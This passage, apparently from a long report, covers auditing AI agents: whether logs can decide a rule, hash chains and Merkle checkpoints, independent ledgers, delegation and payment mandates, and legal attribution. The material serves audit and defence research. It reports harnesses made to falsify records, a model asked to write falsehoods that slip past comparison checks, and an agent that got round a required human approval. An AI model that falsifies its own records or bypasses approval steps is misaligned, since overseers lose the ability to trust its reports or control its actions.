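Action coverage also has a practical weakness, because the auditor has to know how many actions the agent took. Someone with only this log would count four actions and report 100% coverage, even if the agent had taken more. Nian and colleagues let each operator set its own minimum scores and give no guidance on what would be good enough.

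### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

Nian and colleagues state the problem of the missing order date as a general proposition. A rule is undecidable from a log if at least one field the rule requires is absent from every log entry that could help decide it. This follows directly from their definition, which counts a rule as decidable only when the record contains every required field. They admit that the result is not deep, but it means that if the harness never logs order dates, the 30-day rule cannot be checked for any refund the agent has ever paid, and logging more events of the same kind does not help.

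The proposition is slightly too strict for a rule with several conditions. If "at most £200, and less than 30 days old" counts as one rule, a £260 refund breaks it regardless of the order's age. An auditor could therefore find some violations in a log without dates, but could never use it to support a claim that the agent followed the rule. Treating each limit as a separate rule avoids this problem.

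Nian and colleagues note that no later analysis can recover a field that is missing from every entry and left no trace elsewhere. The retailer might be able to recover its order dates from the order system if nobody has overwritten them, but it probably couldn't recover a manager's spoken approval.

### The fields a usable log needs

An operator can work backwards from each rule to the fields that would decide it. The IETF draft sets a minimum for agents in general, but leaves out several fields that the refund rule needs:

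| Field | Example for a refund | In the draft's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, and whom it acts for | Refund agent, for customer 5120 | Yes |
| Tool and requested action | Payment service, refund | Yes |
| Authorisation decision | Permitted | Yes |
| Time and linking identifier | 14 March, 15:20:07; request 7719 | Yes |
| Later withdrawal of permission, and why | Refunds suspended at 16:00 after a fraud alert | Yes |
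| Arguments of the call | Order 8841, £150 | No |
| Facts the rule depends on | Order date of 4 March | No |
| Result | £150 paid, with a confirmation number | No |
| Versions in force | Refund rule v3, with the hash of the model, prompt and tool list | No |
| Failed and blocked attempts | First request, for £260, refused | Only the refusal |

The draft also requires the record to include any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision. Zhao criticises the working group's September 2026 version, which has the same number of minimum fields, for omitting the action's arguments. A log that records "email sent" without the recipient could meet the minimum but could not show whether the claim about P-7 is true. A separate proposal to the IETF would add a signed record, made before a request is sent, that commits to the request's exact contents.

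No single component has all these facts. The order system stores the order date, and the payment company records what it paid. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft, therefore proposes that each participant write its own record and pass on the context that links the records.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that a log of tool calls is too narrow for agents that work over many steps. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness typically replaces older messages with a summary. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle but not a toaster. If the summary drops "not the toaster", the agent may refund both, and a log of tool calls would show both refunds but not the reason for the mistake. Their format also records what went into each summary, what came out, and where the agent got each piece of information.

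Shah and Kathrotia tested their record on 240 scripted runs, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while the full record revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms. The full record also identified the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but this fell to 48.3% without the fields that trace where information came from. Because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, real failures would probably be harder to find. The retailer needs few of these fields to check a £200 limit, but it does need them to find out why the agent paid £240.

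Existing logs often fall well short of even the simpler list. Shah and Kathrotia report that when other researchers replayed recorded agent runs through a program that checks rules over time, the recordings rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because those fields were missing.

Some of the gaps come from how developers build agents. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files, and found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. Seventeen files dealt with human approval, but only one was in the module meant for it. A developer who wanted to log every approval would have to change code in many places.

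### Storage and privacy

Text records take up little storage and can be written quickly. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record. If the retailer's agent handles 10,000 chats a day and writes 20 records for each, it produces about 105 megabytes a day, or 38 gigabytes a year, plus the text of the conversations. Writing a record typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Checking each tool call before it runs takes longer, but Nian and colleagues report a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds for one such system, which is short compared with the second or more that a model usually takes to respond.

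Auditing agents that operate a computer through its screen requires more storage. A screen may never look the same again, so an auditor needs the original images. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the images from a thousand steps can take up hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes. An operator can save space by keeping only part of each image, but must then predict which part a future dispute will be about.

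Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A complete log of the refund agent would contain names, addresses and perhaps a customer's explanation that she is returning a cot after a miscarriage. Data-protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement conflicts with detailed audit records but do not offer a tested way to reconcile the two.

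What a record must contain depends on the rule being checked. An auditor can check P-7 without reading the attachments, because matching hashes show that the file sent was the file approved. But a rule against revealing a customer's identity would be hard to check without the words the agent wrote. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest *keyed hashes*, which an outsider cannot work out by guessing names because computing them requires a secret key. They would keep the full text in a separate encrypted or restricted store. The IETF draft similarly advises services to log an identifier or hash of an access token rather than the token itself, since anyone who obtained the token might be able to use it.

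Deleting records early protects customers' privacy but can leave a customer unable to prove a complaint. The retailer could delete conversations after a few months and keep amounts, order dates and approvals until the deadline for legal claims has passed. For an agent with a long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep any conversation that fed into a stored memory for as long as that memory exists, which could be years.

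### Who should bear the uncertainty when a record is silent?

Zhao leaves open whether missing records count as compliance or as violations. If they counted as compliance, an operator with something to hide would gain by losing its log. But if they counted as violations, a firm whose disk had failed would be found in breach of a rule it may have followed. This could also reward the party that lost the records. The retailer's insurance covers refunds that broke the agent's rules, so the retailer could claim for every refund with a missing order date.

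It makes more sense to leave the verdict undecidable and hold whoever controlled the missing record responsible for the gap. If the retailer never logged order dates, it should not be able to use the missing dates to support an insurance claim or to rebut a customer who says the agent wrongly refused her. If the payment company lost its list, the retailer has a better case for leniency. This approach is still somewhat unfair to a small firm that relies on a supplier's software and has little say over what it logs.

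The parties can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance what happens when a record is missing. The insurer could require the retailer to keep order dates for two years, and exclude from cover any refund without one. The retailer could also forbid the agent to pay a refund until the order date is in the log. A refund without a logged date would then be a violation in itself, provided the auditor can tell that the date was never logged, rather than logged and later deleted.

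## Can a log be trusted when the audited party writes it?

Suppose the retailer now logs every order date, and its log for March shows that every refund complied with the rule. It wants its insurer to renew the policy based on that log. But the retailer's own harness wrote the log, and its staff can edit it. The insurer needs to know whether the entries were true and complete when written, and whether anyone has changed them since. Cryptography can reveal later changes, but finding entries that were false or missing from the start usually requires a record that somebody else wrote.

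### A hash chain with three entries

Suppose the agent paid three refunds on the afternoon of 14 March, one of them over the £200 limit. For each refund, the harness writes an entry and computes a hash from that entry and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

Here h₀ is a fixed starting value. The result is a *hash chain*. A retailer that wanted to hide the £240 refund might change it to £190, which would alter the hashes as follows (they are invented and shortened):

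| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 15:20, order 8841, £150 | a31f | a31f |
| 2. 15:31, order 8850, £240, changed to £190 | 7c02 | e95b |
| 3. 15:44, order 8862, £60 | 5d8e | 20c4 |

If an employee changes only the amount, the insurer recomputes the hash of entry 2, gets e95b instead of the stored 7c02, and detects the edit. If the employee replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 3. But a computer can recompute every later hash in moments, even in a long log, and every link in the new chain will be correct.

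A digital signature on the last hash stops an employee who doesn't have the signing key, but not the retailer, which can sign 20c4 as easily as 5d8e.

A rewritten chain can be detected only if somebody else already holds the original last hash. Suppose the harness sends the insurer a message, called a *checkpoint*, that reads "3 entries, 5d8e" at six o'clock that evening. The retailer can still rewrite its log, but the new chain ends in 20c4, which doesn't match the checkpoint. If the retailer signed both versions, the insurer can also prove to others that the retailer produced both. A checkpoint also reveals deleted entries. Without one, the retailer could remove entry 3 and the remaining two would still form a valid chain.

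In their 1999 work on hash-chained audit logs, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey explained that someone who takes over the computer can't secretly change entries that a checkpoint already covers, but can write anything from then on. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same limit for AI agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their system groups entries into batches and publishes one 32-byte hash per batch on a public blockchain. More frequent batches leave less time for undetected edits. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral keeper for the checkpoints. The blockchain stores only hashes, so the parties must still make sure somebody keeps the log itself.

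### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check one refund against the last hash in a chain, the insurer has to work through every later entry. This is slow for a long log and may expose other customers' refunds. A *Merkle tree* avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. For the same three entries:

L₁ = H(entry 1), L₂ = H(entry 2), L₃ = H(entry 3)

P = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), root = H(P ‖ L₃)

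The insurer holds the root as its checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the retailer sends entry 2, L₁ and L₃. The insurer computes L₂, then P, then the root, and compares the result with its own copy. It never sees the other two refunds, but each entry should include a random value, as a commitment does, so that the insurer can't guess their contents and check the guesses against L₁ and L₃.

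The tree can also prove that a log has only grown. When the log had two entries, its root was P. If the insurer kept P, the retailer only has to send L₃, and the insurer checks that H(P ‖ L₃) equals the new root. If the retailer had changed either of the first two entries, the numbers would not match.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed a tree-based log with short proofs of both kinds in 2009. For a log of 80 million events, their proof is about 3 kilobytes, according to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang's system, which records agents running on people's personal computers, needs 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, to prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the recorder and rebuild the tree, so the roots still have to go to an outside party.

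### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed its entries, but they don't ensure its *completeness*, meaning that every relevant action has an entry. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even a signed log can omit a refund, just as the signed log in the email case lacked an email that the mail gateway had delivered. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not aim to guarantee completeness.

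Zhao proves that an operator's own log can't fill this gap. The proof assumes that:

- the audited party, meaning the agent and its operators, keeps its own log and can sign it, and may omit actions but never invents them
- an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge that record
- an approval that the independent writer attributes to a signed-in account really came from the account's holder.

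Zhao calls an auditor's rule *sound* if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones. Applied to the claim that every refund complied, the argument runs as follows:

1. In one possible world, the agent paid refunds of £150, £190 and £60, all on recent orders, and the log lists all three.
2. In another, it paid the same three refunds and also one of £260, which the harness did not log.
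3. The log is identical in both worlds, and so are its hashes, signatures and checkpoints.
4. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with the hidden refund, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, which leaves "undecidable".

The same argument applies to any log that appears to show full compliance, because there could always be one more unlogged refund. So the retailer can't support its claim with its own log alone, however well it protects the entries. This holds even if the retailer is honest, because the proof requires only that an omission was possible. The payment company's list of payments would distinguish the two worlds, since it would show three payments in one and four in the other.

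An operator's own log can still contradict its claim of compliance. If the retailer's log shows a £240 refund, the agent broke the rule, provided the retailer never attributes to the agent a refund it did not pay. That assumption is reasonable for a firm that wants to look compliant, but weaker for one whose insurance covers refunds that broke the rule, because the retailer could log a clerk's £240 refund as the agent's to get an insurance payout. Without the assumption, the log alone could neither prove nor disprove that the agent complied.

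### A hash chain on false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for programming, for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the software that runs the agent. None of the frameworks kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log written by the harness itself. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, and human reviewers sided with the first model on the disputed one.

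The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, one of the sixteen, and made aider falsify its records while it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a statement that the model had never written, saying that all the tests had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

SWE-agent, another programming tool, left gaps in its logs without any sabotage. When a model sent several tool calls in one message, SWE-agent rejected the message and logged neither it nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, affected 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across all the frameworks tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them were SWE-agent's.

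### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could detect changes by running five of the harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software bugs. They ran each harness twice on each task with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 runs in all.

The researchers then copied 115 of the records and altered each copy in one place by removing, changing or adding something. The changes were subtle enough that a model shown the original and the altered copy side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Three models and a panel of twenty people judged the copies one at a time, without knowing which were altered.

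| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it flagged so many records. Even Sonnet's lower rate of false alarms would be a problem for an insurer, because if one log in twenty were altered, about two-thirds of the logs Sonnet flagged would be unaltered.

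With the records, the models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. Each model also had to quote the passages it relied on and indicate whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported them. Every model overstated the share that was supported, by between 18 and 55 percentage points.

Missing entries were particularly hard to spot. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It flagged all 14 records with the invented statement about the tests, because they contained no sign that anyone had run them. Stronger models may detect more inconsistencies, but a record can omit something without becoming inconsistent.

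### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. A separate program recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Another program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite. This comparison caught all 28 of aider's false records.

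In the strictest test, on 9 November 2026, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5, then altered copies of the resulting records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of the unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

An earlier test shows why it mattered to set the rules before looking at the records. On runs with a DeepSeek model, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations and wrongly flagged one of 115 clean records. However, the researchers had added some exceptions to the rules after seeing those records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 clean records.

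They also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add falsehoods that would escape detection. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. In the refund agent's log, such repetition would make one £150 refund look like two. The researchers then let each ledger entry match only one entry in the harness's record. This stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

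In another experiment, the harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The ledger of messages then contained the same false result, but the ledger of processes held the real one, which revealed the discrepancy in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If the refund agent's harness reported a £1,500 payment as £150 to both the model and the log, the messages would match, and only the payment company's record would show the true amount.

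The study covered only five harnesses and programming tasks of up to seven minutes. The process ledger recorded whether a program succeeded but not what it printed, so a change to the last output of a run could go undetected. The researchers also assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest.

### Where an independent record can come from

An insurer could ask several parties for a record of the refund agent's actions:

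| Writer | What its record can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that handles payment requests | Each request, with its amount and order number | Payments by another route |
| Model provider | Every message to and from the model | Whether the harness did what the model asked |
| Payment company | The amount paid, and when | The order's age, and whether the agent or a clerk requested the payment |
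| Customer | The reply and the money she received | Everyone else's refunds |

Even a log writer outside the audited team may not be independent enough. In Zhao's model, a gateway counts as independent if another team in the same company runs it. That may satisfy the retailer's internal auditor, but an insurer could reasonably object that one manager can give orders to both teams. Dai and colleagues' ledger had the same weakness, so they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The retailer has little influence over a large model provider, but the provider isn't neutral if the dispute is about whether its model caused the loss.

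Some actions may also bypass the independent writer. If staff can issue refunds with their own logins, or the agent can send vouchers through a different service, the payment gateway's log will be incomplete. Dai and colleagues confined each GPT-5.5 run to a network whose only exit was the program that kept the ledger, and no connection got out any other way. The retailer could similarly give only the gateway the credentials needed to make payments.

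### Entries lost by accident

Logs can also lose entries when nobody is cheating. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured the losses when several processes wrote to the same log at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. The system gave no warning of these losses, and 12 lines were broken. A retailer running eight copies of its agent could therefore lose nearly a third of its entries if they all write to one badly designed log.

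*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studied record loss in a service that allows or refuses each tool call and records its decisions in a hash chain. In one test, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Over five deliberate crashes, it lost the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out. All five hash chains still verified, because the missing entries were at the end of the chain.

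Under the safer setting, the service saved each decision before sending it and did not send any decision it couldn't save. Shaw tested this setting in 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a full disk or a broken network connection. The service sent about 125,000 decisions, and none was missing from the log. But Shaw built both the service and the program that checked it, and ran everything on one laptop. The tests did not cover power cuts or dishonest operators.

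Saving a decision before the action can leave entries for actions that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 recorded decisions never reached the program that had requested them, and another 4,548 arrived after the program's usual two-second timeout. A "refund allowed" entry therefore doesn't prove that the customer received any money.

When logging fails, the operator has to choose between stopping the agent and letting it act without a full record. The service Shaw tested lets the agent continue by default and leaves a marker on the agent's own computer. The retailer would do better to stop the agent, since a customer can usually wait an hour for a refund. But a self-driving car can't simply stop in a motorway lane when its disk fills up.

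### What these records cost

Most of the measured delays are short compared with a language model's own response time. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, 99% of its delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds.

| System | What it does | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
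| Agent Flight Recorder | Records and chains each event | 0.048 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Publishes a checkpoint every 100 events | $2.30 per 100,000 events |
| Zhang's recorder | Adds each action to a Merkle tree | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action |
| Aegis | Checks each call and signs a record | 8.3 milliseconds per call |
| Shaw's service | Saves each decision before sending it | About 13 of the 29 milliseconds that a decision takes |
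| Dai and colleagues' ledger | Keeps a second record outside the harness | 1.08 to 2.78 times the storage of the original records |

These times are typical values from different machines and workloads, so they don't show which design is fastest. But they suggest that overhead is a weak reason for having no protected record. If the retailer's agent writes 200,000 entries a day, publishing checkpoints would cost about $4.60 a day at the measured price.

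Speed can still become a problem for a large operator, because a hash chain needs its entries in a single order and writers have to queue. Shaw's service could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The retailer's 200,000 entries average just over two a second, well within that limit. But Shaw estimates that an extra 3 milliseconds on each exchange with the database would roughly halve the rate at which a single chain could accept entries, so a retailer that kept its log in a distant data centre would have less spare capacity for busy periods.

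## Who acted, on whose authority, and who answers for it?

A complete log of a payment may not be enough to determine who made it. Engineers use records to establish which component or account took an action (*technical attribution*). Courts use statutes, contracts and earlier cases to decide whose act it counts as (*legal attribution*). The two can identify different parties, because a program that places an order cannot owe money.

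### One purchase, four handovers

Priya asks her shopping agent to buy a kettle for at most £60. The shopping agent passes the job to another company's agent, which looks for discounts. The discount agent calls a checkout tool, which places an order with a retailer. The retailer charges Priya's card £180 for an espresso machine, and she disputes the charge.

At least three faults could have produced this order. The shopping agent may have left out the £60 limit when it delegated the job, the discount agent may have ignored the limit, or the checkout tool may have sent the wrong product number. In each case, the retailer's log would show the same purchase of one espresso machine for £180, made through Priya's account with her card.

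Identity can disappear at several points in the chain:

| What happened | What the next party sees | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout tool logged in with Priya's password | Priya's account | Whether Priya, her husband or a program placed the order |
| The discount company uses one access key for all its customers | The discount company | Which customer or agent the order was for |
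| The shopping agent did not record that it passed on the job | The discount agent | Who set the task, and with what limit |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), calls fixed access keys an "antipattern". Such a key works for anyone who copies it, does not identify the agent, and typically stays valid for a long time. The draft requires each agent to have its own identifier and credentials that expire. It also prohibits giving the language model access to those credentials, since a malicious web page could cause the model to reveal them.

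Unrecorded delegation is harder to fix. Nian and colleagues observe that monitoring software records which program made a call more reliably than it records the chain of requests behind the call. This is true even of Aegis, which signs a record of every tool call. They also cite research in which an agent serving several users applied one user's settings to another, with no attacker involved. If Priya's husband had allowed the same shopping agent to spend £200, the agent could have applied his limit to her order. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

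### Passing on authority without passing on a password

Priya could give the agent limited authority of its own instead of her password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for the retailer to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person permitted this kind of action. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons:

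1. Priya signs in to an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies her.
2. She registers the shopping agent, which gets a token of its own. This can describe the agent's abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a *delegation token*. It refers to the other two tokens, says what the agent may do, and expires on a set date.
4. The retailer checks all three before it accepts an order.

When one agent passes work to another, the second agent would restate its limits in a structured form for the user or the first agent to approve. If the discount agent replied "one kitchen appliance, at most £200", the log would show where Priya's limit had changed. But if the shopping agent gives the approval, it may approve its own garbled instruction.

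South and colleagues present a design but do not test it. They warn that software can make errors when it turns plain English into exact permissions, and that people who face frequent requests for approval stop reading them. Nian and colleagues add that a delegation token covers the moment of authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes some newer credentials that can only become narrower as they are delegated. With such a credential, the discount agent could reduce Priya's £60 limit but never raise it. Withdrawing permission is more complicated when several people share an agent. Under VERA, one of the designs in the survey, an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. So if Priya withdrew her permission, the discount agent might still be able to order from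 the retailer on another customer's authority. The log would have to tie each order to a particular grant to show whose authority the agent had used.

### Why a click is not a grant

Under the IETF draft, the authorisation server gives the agent an access token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. A tool that calls another service should exchange this token for a new one meant for that service, because if it forwarded the original, every extra holder could misuse it. Within a service, a *transaction token* can fix the details of one transaction, so a thief who copied the token for a £60 payment could not use it to pay £180.

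Suppose the shopping agent had displayed "Buy this for £180?" and Priya had clicked "yes". As in the email case, the click alone would not count. The agent would still have to get a grant from the authorisation server, which might send a request to an app on Priya's phone and wait for her to approve it there. This step is needed because the agent's own software asks the question and records the answer, so a faulty or hijacked agent could display £60 and record £180. With a grant, the server holds a separate record of the approval.

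Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing standard for phone approvals does not fit well when the need for approval arises mid-task. Zhao points out that a grant does not show what Priya understood. Even without a grant, a court could treat her click as consent to the purchase.

### What signed mandates would settle

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, is meant to give retailers and payment companies proof of what a shopper authorised. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

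The protocol relies on *mandates*, signed statements of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two. The checkout mandate shows the retailer that the agent may buy these goods, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. For a purchase in Priya's absence, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts *open* mandates: one kettle, at most £60, by Friday. It repeats its understanding of the task to Priya.
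2. She approves them on a *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching secret key can use them.
3. The retailer signs the basket, with its goods and price.
4. The agent signs *closed* mandates that contain a hash of that basket.
5. The retailer and the payment companies check the basket against Priya's conditions, then return signed receipts.

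In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash of the basket, repeats the checks on the mandates, and confirms that each receipt belongs to its mandate. The results would separate several explanations of the £180 charge:

| What the documents contain | What they would establish |
|---|---|
| Open mandate for a kettle up to £60, basket with a £180 espresso machine | The retailer and the payment companies should have refused the order |
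| Open mandate for "a kitchen appliance up to £200" | The purchase fell within what Priya signed, so the argument moves to how the agent drafted the mandate and whether she read it |
| Mandate and basket both for a £55 kettle | The agent bought the right thing, and something went wrong at the retailer or in payment |

The second row is the most awkward for Priya because the shopping agent writes the text she signs. Verifiers may also accept a mandate without Priya's own credential if they trust the agent's provider. Such a mandate would be weaker evidence if she blames the provider.

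Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. In Priya's chain, the discount agent could find the product and let the shopping agent sign for it. If the shopping agent shared its secret key instead, nobody could tell which agent had signed.

An agent might also reuse a mandate. AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. This rule prevents the agent from buying two kettles on one authorisation only if the agent obeys it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that other researchers have added checks that let a mandate work only once. Its own design sets aside the money from the user's limit before issuing a single-use credential, so two simultaneous orders cannot both spend the same £60.

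AP2 lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network among those who might be accountable for a wrong purchase, but it does not decide who pays. It aims only to supply evidence that would help payment networks set the rules. The specification also leaves open how long anyone must keep the mandates and how a party to a dispute would obtain them.

### Recovering authorship when only the text survives

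Agents' work often ends up in emails and reports that carry no log. If four agents wrote a product comparison that misled Priya, an investigator might have only the finished text. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose *implicit execution tracing*, which embeds a hidden signal of each agent's identity in its choice of words.

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a list of likely candidates. With tracing, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the chance of some candidates and lowers that of others, in a pattern that changes with the preceding words. An auditor who holds all the keys gives each token j a score xⱼ(a) for how well it fits agent a's pattern. The auditor then averages the scores over a window of w tokens that starts at position t:

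f(t, a) = (1/w) · (xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a))

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch, and a lasting change in which agent ranks highest suggests that another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text, with no hidden signal, got less than a third right. Older watermarking methods adapted for the purpose reached about 74% to 84%. The hidden signal did not significantly change accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

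Identifying the agent at fault is much harder than identifying the author. On recorded failures with every agent's name intact, the methods tested with tracing picked the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. When the researchers removed the names, the methods picked the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with tracing and 0% to 4.2% without it. Tracing therefore provides a useful lead, but an investigator who relied on it when names were missing would still blame the wrong agent more than three times in four. Tracing found the exact step that caused the failure in only 4% to 15% of cases.

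Tracing also works only if every agent cooperates before anything goes wrong. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and the researchers did not test agents that forge or suppress it. Tracing could help show who wrote the misleading comparison, but an order for an espresso machine is just a product number and a price, which is too little text to contain the signal.

### Whose act is it in law?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. South and colleagues note that the Act may also let someone undo a mistake they made while dealing with a company's program, if the program offered no reasonable way to correct it. This would help Priya if she had mistyped an order herself, but it is less clear that it helps when her agent made the mistake.

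Under the law of agency, a person can also be bound by an agent's act if an outsider reasonably believed that the agent had authority, even if it did not. This rule of *apparent authority* developed for human agents, and South and colleagues consider its application to AI uncertain. If it did apply, the records would matter a good deal, because a retailer that saw Priya's usual account and card could reasonably think the order was hers unless it had also received a mandate for a £60 kettle.

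Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts when no person was watching. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update some security credentials and lost its feed of market prices. A trading firm's algorithm then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades should be reversed because the trading firm knew of the mistake. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a working group convened by Singapore's media and technology regulator, explains how the court divided. The majority looked at what the algorithm's programmer knew when writing it, found no knowledge of the mistake, and upheld the trades. The minority asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen a gross error.

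Suppose a fault at the retailer cut the price of the £180 espresso machine to 72p, and a buyer's agent ordered fifty. Under the minority's approach, the retailer could probably cancel the order, since anybody would recognise the price as a mistake. Under the majority's approach, its right to cancel would depend on whether the buyer's programmer had foreseen such prices and set out to exploit them.

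The algorithm in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so it made sense for the test to look at its programmer's intentions. IMDA's group considered it an open question whether the same test suits an AI agent, which may make choices that no programmer contemplated. The test could also let a company avoid liability when its agent behaves unexpectedly. The minority's test avoids this problem, but the parties may not know whether a contract stands until a court decides what was reasonable.

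An agent's instructions help with attributing its actions as well as auditing them. IMDA's group suggests that when an agent follows its instructions, the law can "look through" the agent to the person who gave them. If the agent departs from them, there may be no human intention behind the act. The group heard of a real agent that needed approval from the head of engineering to release a bug fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way round the restriction.

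A company may still have to answer to outsiders for an agent that broke its rules. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The Canadian tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned incorrect information, not a payment or an order. But it suggests the retailer could not turn away a customer merely by proving that its agent's promise broke the refund rule.

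Negligence law does not always excuse surprising conduct either. A claimant usually has to show that the *type* of harm was foreseeable, not the way it came about. In one of IMDA's examples, a company that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but can foresee that it may lose people money. Some members of the group argued that since agents are known to be unpredictable, everyone who builds or uses one has accepted that risk. Most thought that contract and negligence law, with some adaptation, could deal with many cases. The group did not settle who should bear the loss when everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still did something nobody could have foreseen.

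Strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, would spare Priya from working out which of several companies went wrong. One version would make a single company compensate her first, then let it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The group worried that this liability might have no clear limits, and that people protected from the cost of mistakes might take less care.

### How supplier contracts place the loss on the customer

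Between businesses, the contract often decides the matter before any of these doctrines apply. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, finds that many technology agreements leave the customer with the risk of what an agent does, even when the customer set it up correctly. Suppose the retailer pays £6,000 a year for its refund agent, and the agent wrongly pays out £90,000 in one weekend:

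| Typical term | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|
| The supplier provides the software "as is" | The supplier never promised that the agent would follow the refund rule |
| The supplier covers only intellectual-property claims by outsiders | The retailer bears the cost if customers sue over the agent's mistakes |
| The supplier is not liable for lost profits, lost data or indirect losses | The supplier may argue that much of the loss falls into these categories |
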